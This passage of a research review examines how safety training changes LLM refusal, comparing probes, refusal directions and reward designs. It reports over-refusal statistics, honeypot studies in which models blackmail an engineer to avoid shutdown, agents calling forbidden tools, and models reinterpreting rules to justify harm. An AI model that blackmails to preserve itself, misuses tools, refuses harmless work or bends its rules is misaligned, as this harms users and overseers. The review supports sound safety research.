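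These results show that the probes failed to isolate harm, but the models may still represent it. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harm, but they asked only about the original prompts, where word counts also predict safety well. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a much better test.

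The objection is stronger against some of the studies above than others. Chua and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues, both contrasted AdvBench with UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so phrasing could have shaped their directions and probes. Arditi and colleagues' contrast between harmful benchmarks and Alpaca has the same weakness. Their interventions show that these directions affect behaviour, but if a model uses phrasing to decide when to refuse, intervening on a direction for phrasing would affect behaviour too. HARC's low over-refusal on XSTest is separate evidence against the objection, because a model that had tied refusal more closely to alarming words should have done worse there. For the refusal cliff, the effect of switching off attention heads is better evidence than the probe's scores.

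Zhao and colleagues' analysis of mistakes is some evidence that the signal they found doesn't just track alarming words. Harmless prompts that a model refuses probably tend to sound alarming, yet their representations at the end of the instruction were closer to the harmless cluster. If the signal tracked alarming words, they would have been closer to the harmful cluster. Phrasing could still explain some of the result if the refused harmless prompts resembled other harmless prompts in form.

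The matched pairs in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* control for phrasing most directly, since the cannabis and tomato prompts have almost the same structure. They do not rule out an effect of trigger words, because only the harmful prompt contains "illegal cannabis". Adding pairs in which the harmless prompt uses alarming words and the harmful one uses bland words would test for both.

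### What safety training changes

Training could strengthen a model's harm signal, its link to refusal, or something else entirely. As a simplified model, suppose that the tendency to refuse is

$$R = a \cdot \text{harm} + b \cdot \text{alarm} + c$$

where harm is 1 if the model represents the request as harmful, and alarm is 1 if the wording is alarming. The link between harm and refusal is a, the reliance on wording is b, and the general readiness to refuse is c. Without lookalikes or blandly worded harmful requests in the training data, the reward cannot separate a from b.

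Some of the harm signal appears to exist before safety training. Arditi and colleagues found that base models already express the direction that chat models use for refusal. Wang and colleagues' probes detected harm about equally well in base models and their chat versions. On an unfamiliar dataset, accuracy was 33.1% for the base version of Gemma and 34.2% for the chat version, while the chat versions of Llama and Qwen did slightly worse than their bases. However, probes this unreliable might miss a real change from training.

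In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo 1*, Maruyama and Pace tracked the signal across 39 saved copies of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. They measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one along the harmfulness direction, where 50% is chance. With ordinary test prompts, the score was very high even for the untrained network, which strongly supports Wang and colleagues' objection. On Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts, the untrained network was near chance and later copies generally scored higher, so the model learned something relevant during pretraining. It may have learned which words have violent meanings rather than which requests would cause harm, because the cleaned prompts contain no such words.

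The harmfulness direction changed most between the base model and the supervised fine-tuning stage, and the change persisted in later stages. Directions from late in pretraining steered the finished model modestly, while directions from after fine-tuning steered it much more strongly. This difference could reflect a stronger link between harm and refusal (a larger *a*). But it could also arise because the later directions came from models more similar to the one that Maruyama and Pace steered. Steering the model from each stage with its own direction would distinguish between the two explanations.

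In the finished model, adding the harmfulness direction sometimes made the model refuse almost always, while subtracting it lowered the refusal rate only modestly from about 31%. Something besides that direction must therefore contribute to refusal, as b and c do in the simplified model.

Post-training also changes the refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model's refusal direction generally steers its fine-tuned versions poorly. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, and a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. Every method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The direction from training on reasoning differed most. In Llama and Qwen, it also grew stronger gradually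 across layers instead of peaking in the later middle layers.

Some of these differences may come from the number of prompts rather than the type of training, because the preference method used 11,179 prompts and the other two used 20,000. Nguyen and colleagues extracted their directions by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, so they cannot tell a change in the refusal signal from a change in the harm signal.

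Training can change whether a model refuses without removing its harm signal. Zhao and colleagues found that this signal was largely unchanged in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions, although a safety reward trains models in the opposite direction.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a binary safety reward. Nguyen and colleagues left out reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own answers, because the changing data and rewards would have made the methods harder to compare. Liu and colleagues measured a rise in over-refusal after GRPO, but the model could have come to rely more on alarming words, become readier to refuse, or had its harm signal start responding to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Measuring the harm signal on matched prompts before and after the run, and steering both versions of the model, each with its own harmfulness direction,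 would help to distinguish these explanations.

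## Whether finer rewards and stated reasons teach more than one bit

A finer reward can separate answers that a yes-or-no reward treats as equal, such as a flat refusal and a careful partial answer. An experiment testing whether this detail teaches a model more about harm would have to change only the number of reward levels, while keeping the prompts, the budget and the grader's information the same. Most comparisons change several of these at once. Explanations of why a request is harmful might also teach more than a verdict alone, but researchers have mostly tested them with supervised fine-tuning, not with rewards.

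### One judge, two kinds of reward

Lee and colleagues came closest to a clean test when they compared two rewards for harmful prompts, the safety judge Jev's probability and its rounded verdict. The prompts, the judge, the number of calls to it and the reward on all other prompts stayed the same. The probability reward had left fewer harmful answers in the judge's blind spot. These are the benchmark results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after two runs with each reward:

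| Measure (%) | Before training | Probability reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on HarmBench | 28.7 | 4.0 and 15.3 | 16.3 and 16.7 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 8.0 | 6.0 and 7.2 | 4.8 and 2.8 |
| Over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset | 28.7 | 25.6 and 15.7 | 9.0 and 24.0 |

The model trained with the probability reward resisted many more attacks than the one trained with the binary reward in the first run but only slightly more in the second, and it refused more XSTest prompts in both. If failed attacks count as refusals, d′ on HarmBench and XSTest is about 3.3 with the probability reward and 2.6 with the binary one in the first run, and 2.5 and 2.9 in the second. With OR-Bench as the harmless set, the probability reward does slightly better in both runs. Two runs with the same reward differ about as much as the two rewards do, so the experiment doesn't show that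 the finer reward made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also tested only the two extremes, not rewards with three or five levels.

The finer reward may have helped mainly because GRPO learns by comparing rewards within a group of answers, and far more groups had identical rewards in the binary runs. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows how severe this problem can get outside safety. A pass-or-fail reward gave zero to 5,979 of 6,000 answers, including one that met 92% of its checklist. The answers came in groups of six, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups had differing rewards and could have taught the model anything. Two graded rewards gave a non-zero score to 62.2% of answers.

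A different pass mark might solve much of this problem without adding any reward levels. In the medical study, an easier pass mark would have let more answers pass. In Lee and colleagues' binary runs, an answer passed if its probability of harm was below 0.5, and a stricter pass mark would probably have left more groups with both passing and failing answers. Neither study tested a different pass mark.

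More levels can also make training worse. *CoRPO* (2025) compared a four-value rating scale with one from 0 to 10. The coarser scale raised the average score on tasks like those in training from 0.37 to 0.56. The paper attributes this gain to removing minor partial credits, which gave a better learning signal.

### A checklist for agents

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, compared a detailed reward with two coarse ones for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools such as a web search or a file manager. Their reward comes from a rubric, a checklist that GPT-5.1 writes separately for each training task. Every item is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool or put a password into a tool's input. The items fall into four groups: choice of tools, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. The score for group i and the total reward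 are

$$r_i = 2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}} - 1, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where c is 1 if the agent meets an item and 0 if not, α is the item's importance and w is the group's weight. On harmful tasks, the weights are 3 for choice of tools, 0.5 for tool inputs, 2.5 for the final response and 0 for helpfulness. The detail therefore comes from adding up many binary judgements.

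The first coarse reward, Rule, is 1 if the model refuses a harmful task without calling any tool, calls any tool on a harmless task, or calls only approved tools on a sensitive task, and 0 otherwise. The second, GuardModel, is +1 if Qwen3Guard rates the exchange safe and −1 otherwise. Qwen3Guard receives only the user's request and the final response, not the tool calls.

Suppose that Qwen3Guard judges each response correctly, and that an agent either meets or fails all the items in a group. With acceptable tool inputs throughout, the rewards on a harmful task would be:

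| Agent's behaviour | Rule | GuardModel | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and calls no tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls a forbidden tool, then refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Calls a forbidden tool and reports success | 0 | −1 | −0.83 |

GuardModel gives full reward to an agent that does the damage and then apologizes. Rule's reward is just as coarse but avoids this failure, so the cause is what the guard can read, not the number of reward levels.

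All three rewards used GRPO on the same 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful. In the results, average risk is the mean failure rate on four safety benchmarks, and tool skill is accuracy on ordinary tool-calling tasks:

| Model | Measure (%) | Before training | Rule | GuardModel | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Average risk | 52.7 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool skill | 83.7 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
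| Qwen3-14B | Average risk | 54.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Tool skill | 85.3 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Average risk | 37.1 | 24.6 | 20.7 | 28.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Tool skill | 68.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.0 |

A coarse reward was enough to produce most of the safety gain on both Qwen models. The rubric beat the better coarse reward by 8.3 points on the 8B model but only 1.6 on the 14B model. On GLM-4.7-Flash, both coarse runs broke down in all three attempts, and the models produced repetitive text or stopped calling tools. Their risk scores were low only because they no longer worked well enough to do much harm.

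The breakdowns suggest that the rubric makes training more stable, but its reward also included a penalty of 0.6 for leaving the reasoning empty, which the formulas for the coarse rewards lack. The rubrics also contain more information than the coarse rewards, because GPT-5.1 writes them with access to notes on how to evaluate the task and details of the simulated environment that the agent cannot read directly. It isn't obvious which kind of reward takes more computation. A strong model must write the rubrics in advance, but simple programs can then check every item except whether the agent refused, while GuardModel runs an 8-billion-parameter model on every answer.

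What the rubric's items check seems to matter more than how many there are. Without the items on the final response, the 8B model's safety score (100 minus its average risk) fell from 84.1 to 72.1, below the 75.8 achieved with Rule, even though the reduced rubric still had many more levels. Without the items on tool inputs, the safety score rose to 90.3, but tool skill fell to 75.7%. *SafeGRPO* (2025), a method for models that process both images and text, likewise lost safety on every benchmark when it lacked either its reward for the model's safety label or its reward for the model's behaviour.

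None of this shows that the rubric taught a better understanding of harm. The test of tool skill uses ordinary requests, so it would not detect an agent that refuses harmless requests that look harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a phone. The agents trained with coarse rewards delete two apps, one of them for banking, while the rubric-trained agent asks which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues present this as recognizing the risk of losing data, but the agent's written reasoning gives a different explanation, that no tool can show how large the apps are.

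### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Kim and colleagues used different rewards for different prompts in TARS, the recipe whose early version collapsed into refusals when it trained on harmful prompts alone. In the final version, the reward for an answer in the right format is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{harmful prompt, } s < 0.1 \\ 1 - s & \text{harmful prompt, } s \ge 0.1 \\ h & \text{harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

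where s is a moderation service's highest harmfulness score for the answer and h is a helpfulness score. The small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 2,000 prompts, and the researchers varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer, but it also refused more harmless prompts and reasoned for less time.

The researchers then replaced the safety score on harmful prompts with the general preference score they already used on harmless ones. The resulting models had almost the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, but over a narrower range. A separate safety reward therefore gave developers more choice about how cautious to make the model, but did not clearly improve its judgement. Adding lookalikes without changing the rewards did improve the trade-off, much as contrast prompts had for Liu and colleagues.

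Models that reasoned before answering also had a better trade-off than models that answered at once, even when both were trained with the same prompts and rewards. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on the same prompts did worse overall than models trained by reinforcement learning without any reasoning. Among responses that completed their reasoning, the TARS model withstood 94.5% of attacks that repeatedly reworded the request, compared with 73.0% for the model that imitated DeepSeek-R1.

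Kim and colleagues also found that TARS moved the model's activations for attack prompts farther from those for XSTest's harmless prompts. This is weak evidence that the model represented harm better, because they measured the gap after compressing the activations to two dimensions, which can distort distances. The attack prompts also contained machine-optimized text, which made them easy to recognize without representing harm.

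TARS rewards only the answer, apart from a check on format. Kim and Kumar's SEAR also rewards the reasoning separately. On harmful prompts, the model earns more if its reasoning explores the harmful interpretation, up to a cap of 0.3, and if its final answer is safe. This is meant to give the model practice in recovering from a harmful line of thought, so that it does not have to refuse at the first sign of danger.

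They compared three ways of assigning the rewards. Suppose the reasoning scores 0.3 for exploration and the answer scores 1 for safety:

| Method | Reward on reasoning tokens | Reward on answer tokens | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 1 | 0.892 |
| Sum for the whole output | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.930 |

When Kim and Kumar summed the rewards, answers became safe early in training and the exploration reward then dominated. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. They then stopped updating on outputs whose answers were already fully safe, but this made the reasoning less harmful, even though the exploration reward was meant to encourage harmful reasoning. Using separate rewards avoided both problems because GRPO could compare reasoning with reasoning and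 answers with answers.

All three methods used the same data, starting model and reward models, and each final model averaged the weights of four runs. This makes SEAR one of the better-controlled comparisons, but the methods differ in more than the number of reward levels. The answer-only reward never encourages harmful reasoning, so switching to the summed reward changes the goal of training. Splitting the sum into separate rewards changes which tokens receive each reward, and SEAR also skips updates on outputs whose answer earned an average reward.

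The gains are also small on a lenient measure. The combined score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + C^2}{2}}$$

where D is the share of attacks the model withstands and C is the share of harmless prompts it answers. A model that refused everything would have D = 1 and C = 0, and would still score 0.71. A separate test gives SEAR some further support. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with harmful text, its average answer safety on two sets of prompts was 0.901 and 0.815, compared with 0.894 and 0.798 for the sum and 0.869 and 0.769 for the answer-only reward. But if users can read the reasoning, the harmful exploration could itself be dangerous.

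### The cost of a stock refusal

The clearest evidence about written explanations comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each of 256 answers to harmful prompts into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models on different arrangements of these parts, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions, and kept the prompts and training settings the same each time.

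The next table shows how many requests Llama-3.1-8B answered afterwards. Higher is better in the first two columns, which cover harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and lower is better in the last, which averages two sets of harmful requests.

| Training answer to harmful prompts | XSTest (%) | OKTest (%) | Harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 44 | 2.5 |
| Stock refusal, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 |
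| Rationale, then stock refusal | 60 | 54 | 3 |
| Varied refusals, then rationale | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 | 46 | 3 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 | 4 |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 80 | 72 | 4.5 |

Putting a stock refusal in front of the rationale cut the share of XSTest prompts answered from 71% to 39%. The full rationale was still there, so a loss of information does not explain the drop. A polite opening with no refusal in it lowered the share nearly as much, which suggests that the repetition is the cause. If answers to harmful prompts open with the same few words, the model can learn to produce those words whenever a prompt looks alarming, and the rest of the answer then follows from them.

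Another experiment linked the effect to particular words. Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to answers to prompts containing one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model's answer rate on harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, while its rates on "drug", "kill" and "steal" questions hardly changed. The effect was less specific for "money" questions, where the rate fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was a different one. Each figure comes from only 50 questions.

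The rationale-only models were slightly more willing to answer harmful requests, so part of the improvement could come from refusing less in general. A rough calculation suggests that discrimination also improved, with d′ rising from about 1.8 with the refusal and rationale together to 2.1 with the rationale alone and 2.4 when the rationale names the requested act. The harmful column is less reliable than the others because the automatic judge agreed only moderately with people on harmful requests (κ = 0.48).

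Length does not explain the result. One-sentence rationales were about as long as the stock refusals and still led to far fewer false refusals. The advantage also appeared in all four model families and in several larger and smaller models.

Kim and Kim did not test these answers as reward targets, and some existing graders would discourage them. If a reply to a harmful prompt only explains why an act is dangerous, it could fail AlphaAlign's phrase check, even though the explanation seems to be the more useful part of the answer.

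### Showing a model why

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on a different problem. It studied honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. For example, a model learns that a company plans to shut it down, and the model has the chance to blackmail an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of honeypot.

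The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it had declined the harmful option, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions about ethics and removed the instructions before training. These responses also declined the harmful option but explained the values behind the choice, and the best version lowered the rate to about 3%. Both datasets had passed the same yes-or-no filter, so a binary reward for declining would have scored them equally.

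When the researchers chose training responses using a finer score, from Anthropic's preference model, the results were even worse than with the yes-or-no filter. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated on what counts as good behaviour in these situations.

The honeypots in training closely resembled those in the test, so the researchers also built a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice:

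| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Harmful option taken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Declined honeypots | 30 | 15 |
| Declined honeypots with ethical reasoning | about 29 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot dataset with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model never faced a dilemma of its own in training. It also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on honeypots without the added reasoning reduced misbehaviour in honeypots but not on held-out measures.

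These results support teaching reasons, but the reasons were not the only thing that changed. The most important step in making the advice data was a final rewrite, in which Claude revised each response using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The rewrite may have improved the reasoning, but it also put more of the constitution's content into the training data. Some of the honeypot comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

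Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues say they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. They also say the gains from their alignment data lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning on harmlessness, but they give no figures for either claim. In another reinforcement learning experiment, they kept the same user requests but added descriptions of tools the model did not need and more varied system prompts. Behaviour on the honeypots improved slightly but significantly faster, which is evidence for varied prompts rather than for finer rewards.

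### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

Developers can also train a model on the reasons for a behaviour before training it on the behaviour itself. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, which describes its intended behaviour. In a small demonstration, two copies of a Llama model first trained on different explanations for the same preferences about cheese. One copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the other's based them on pro-American values. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other gave more pro-American answers about politics.

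The conversations fitted both values, just as a set of safety labels can fit both a rule about words and a rule about harm. The earlier reading determined which value the model learned from them. On honeypots, the extra stage followed by fine-tuning reduced harmful choices from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, without the extra stage, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, that method caught up on Qwen3-32B.

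Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons help more than additional detail. They wrote three specs with the same five rules and gave the models equal amounts of training text about each. One spec contained only the rules, a second explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided the rules into more specific subrules. Both longer specs reduced harmful choices, but explanations were better than subrules at keeping models from reinterpreting their own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This comparison controls the amount of text better than most, but it varies the text a model reads rather than what earns a reward.

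The effect can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models a fictional job assigning crews to trading voyages. They first trained some models on documents about following a charter of rules and others on documents about maximizing profit. They then trained both groups on examples where following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

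The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 training examples with cases that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other group fell from 92% to 46%. Models that changed their choices in this way still described and endorsed the charter in conversation. The replaced examples made up only 2% of the training set, but they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. A small number of wrong safety labels could do similar damage if they covered most of the lookalikes.

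Reading about a rule was also a poor substitute for fine-tuning on demonstrations of it. When fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven rules, a model that had read about all seven followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with GRPO in a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. After supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points. After GRPO without written reasoning, the same reading raised it by only 8 points, and most choices favoured profit. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose profit.
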